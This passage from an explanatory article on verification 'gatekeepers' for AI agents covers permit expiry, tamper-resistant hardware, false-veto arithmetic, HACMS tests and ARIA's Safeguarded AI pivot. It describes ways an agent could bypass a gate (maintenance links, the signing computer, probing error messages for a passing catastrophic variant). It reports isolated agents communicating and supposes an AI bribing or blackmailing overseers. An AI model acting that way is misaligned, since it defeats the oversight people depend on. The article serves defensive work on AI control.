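Expiry also protects against a broken connection. If the equipment loses contact with the gatekeeper, the permit runs out and the backup takes over without anyone sending an order.

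The gatekeeper has to finish checking each renewal before the old permit expires, so a proof that takes an hour to check is no use for a five-second permit. Renewal also doesn't remove the risk of an inaccurate model, because the model's errors add up over the same number of steps under many short permits as under one long one, unless somebody uses the time to improve the model.

### Making the gate the only way out

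All these arrangements assume that the agent can affect the world only through the gate. If the equipment also accepts commands through a maintenance connection, or the agent can reach the computer that signs permits, the agent can bypass even the best verifier. Such assumptions do fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

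In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the gate into the equipment. Secure hardware inside a DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would check for a proof of safety before the machine acted. An attacker planning to spread an engineered virus would then face separate checks on the design software, the chips that run it, the synthesiser and the drones. Other secure hardware would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid giving small groups too much power because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

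The hardware also has to resist physical attack. An attacker with enough energy can destroy almost any device, so the aim is to stop the attacker from taking control of it. The device could have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If these detected an intrusion, the device would erase its cryptographic keys so it could no longer authorise anything. It might also destroy any dangerous chemicals or biological material inside.

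Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this lets an attacker disable equipment by setting off its sensors. That would mostly be an inconvenience for a DNA synthesiser, but on a power grid it could cause the blackout that the gate was meant to prevent, so the backup controller would have to work without the keys.

Parts of this design already exist, such as the secure sections of phone chips that store keys. But Tegmark and Omohundro say that proving a device will detect every physically possible attack is a problem for future research. They argue that such a proof is necessary, because if a computer has no proof of safety, some way to violate safety must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is a good reason to want a proof, but a proof about a chip relies on a model of the chip, and the Rowhammer attack showed that such models can be incomplete.

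### What false vetoes cost

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, one of which would be catastrophic, and the gatekeeper judges 1% of harmless actions and 1% of catastrophic ones wrongly. It then vetoes about

999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

harmless actions, and there is a 1% chance that it lets the catastrophe through. Only about one veto in 10,000 is justified.

In many systems, people could review the vetoes and release the harmless actions. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take about ten months of full-time work. But if the overseers can't assess the actions, more time doesn't help. If they release a fraction f of the vetoed actions without being able to tell which are dangerous, the probability that the catastrophe gets through is

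0.01 + 0.99 × f

Releasing half of the vetoed actions raises the risk from 1% to about 50%. The overseers must either let every veto stand or accept a risk they can't estimate.

Adding a second gatekeeper with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, can reduce one kind of error but increases the other. If either gatekeeper can veto an action, the chance of missing the catastrophe falls to one in 10,000, but false vetoes roughly double to 20,000. If both must agree on a veto, false vetoes fall to about 100, but the chance of a miss rises to 2%. Gatekeepers that share a world model will also share many of its errors, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

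The agent could instead revise a vetoed action and try again. ARIA's original plan included software that returns a counterexample or an informative error message when a proof fails, which would let an honest agent fix many false vetoes without human help. But a hostile agent could use the same messages to search for a catastrophic action that passes. If each variant of a catastrophic plan has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 variants will pass.

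A gatekeeper that requires a proof avoids this problem, because repeated attempts don't help against a sound checker. But if the specification or the model omits the danger, the gatekeeper may approve a catastrophic action at the first attempt. Its rate of false vetoes could also be far above 1%.

On the power grid, false vetoes can themselves do damage. If the shield wrongly vetoed 1% of commands, an agent that sends one command a second would lose control to the backup 864 times a day. That is another reason to approve a whole controller in advance instead of checking each command.

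### Verified software under attack

The best evidence that engineers can build such a gate comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. HACMS aimed to use formally verified software to protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

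At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles' documents and source code. They found serious flaws in every vehicle and could take over the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks, with full knowledge of the new design, and failed to break in.

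The next test more closely resembles a gatekeeper with an untrusted agent inside the system. The researchers used the verified seL4 kernel to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for ordinary, unverified camera software. They gave the attackers full administrator access to the camera's partition. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera software but could not escape the partition or disturb the flying.

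Boeing configured the helicopter in a similar way, and the attackers failed there too. DARPA (2025) reports that the team was confident enough to repeat the experiment in flight with two test pilots on board, that the attackers again stayed confined, and that the pilots noticed no loss of performance. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route around hills in Arizona on its own, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls. The quadcopter later went to DEF CON, a hacker conference, where the attackers failed again, according to Gernot (2021) on the seL4 mailing list.

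In its last phase, HACMS added a verified geofence, which is very close to a catastrophe blocker. It overrides all other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived with malware could make the helicopter leave that area.

These results are impressive for enforcement, but they have limits. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to it, and radio jamming could still cut the quadcopter off from its operator. They also describe tests of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The tests found bugs in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware, but six years of processor time revealed no errors in the code it generated. The attackers were human experts who had six weeks, and an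 AI agent could try many more approaches. Above all, compliance with the geofence was easy to judge, since anyone can check whether a helicopter is inside a line on a map.

Aircraft collision avoidance requires more prediction. ACAS X, developed for the US aviation regulator, advises pilots to climb or descend using a table that software computed in advance from a Markov decision process, much as it would compute a shield. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2015) proves in which situations each piece of advice is safe under precise assumptions. It also reports cases where advice from a version of the real system conflicted with the proof. The verification could expose errors because the motion of two aircraft is simple enough to model.

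### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA set out in 2024 to test gatekeepers on more complex physical systems. It looked for problems that were scientifically well understood and difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. The power grid was one such problem. According to ARIA (2024), balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a 1% saving would have been worth £70 million. ARIA also listed clinical trials, supply chains and mobile phone networks. The DNA order would not have met ARIA's criteria, because scientists don't know enough about what new sequences do.

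The programme also had a political aim. ARIA argued that countries and companies might agree to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers if the approach could make AI safe within 15 years and, along the way, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. In November 2025, it cancelled the call shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would not have selected a winner. ARIA moved the money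 to software for writing, checking and auditing formal models.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA says this plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk models openly available, and that they have since done so. It also says reliable tools are most urgently needed in cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier. Dalrymple added that results come faster in cybersecurity than in physical industries. By May 2026, ARIA also thought that the international agreement it had hoped for had become less likely.

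Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who has since become ARIA's chief executive, makes this look achievable. But a firewall protects a grid only from outsiders. The original plan also posed a harder question, which was whether a command from the grid's own authorised agent would cause a blackout, and a firewall doesn't determine that.

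The first round of physical projects is continuing, but its published results are preparatory, and none comes from a gatekeeper controlling a real grid or supply chain. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a method for coordinating large numbers of devices, such as electric cars and heat pumps, within the network's limits. It also lists a study of how AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting the power their chips use. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners.

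ARIA is inviting teams to build critical security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner attacks each system. It has not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
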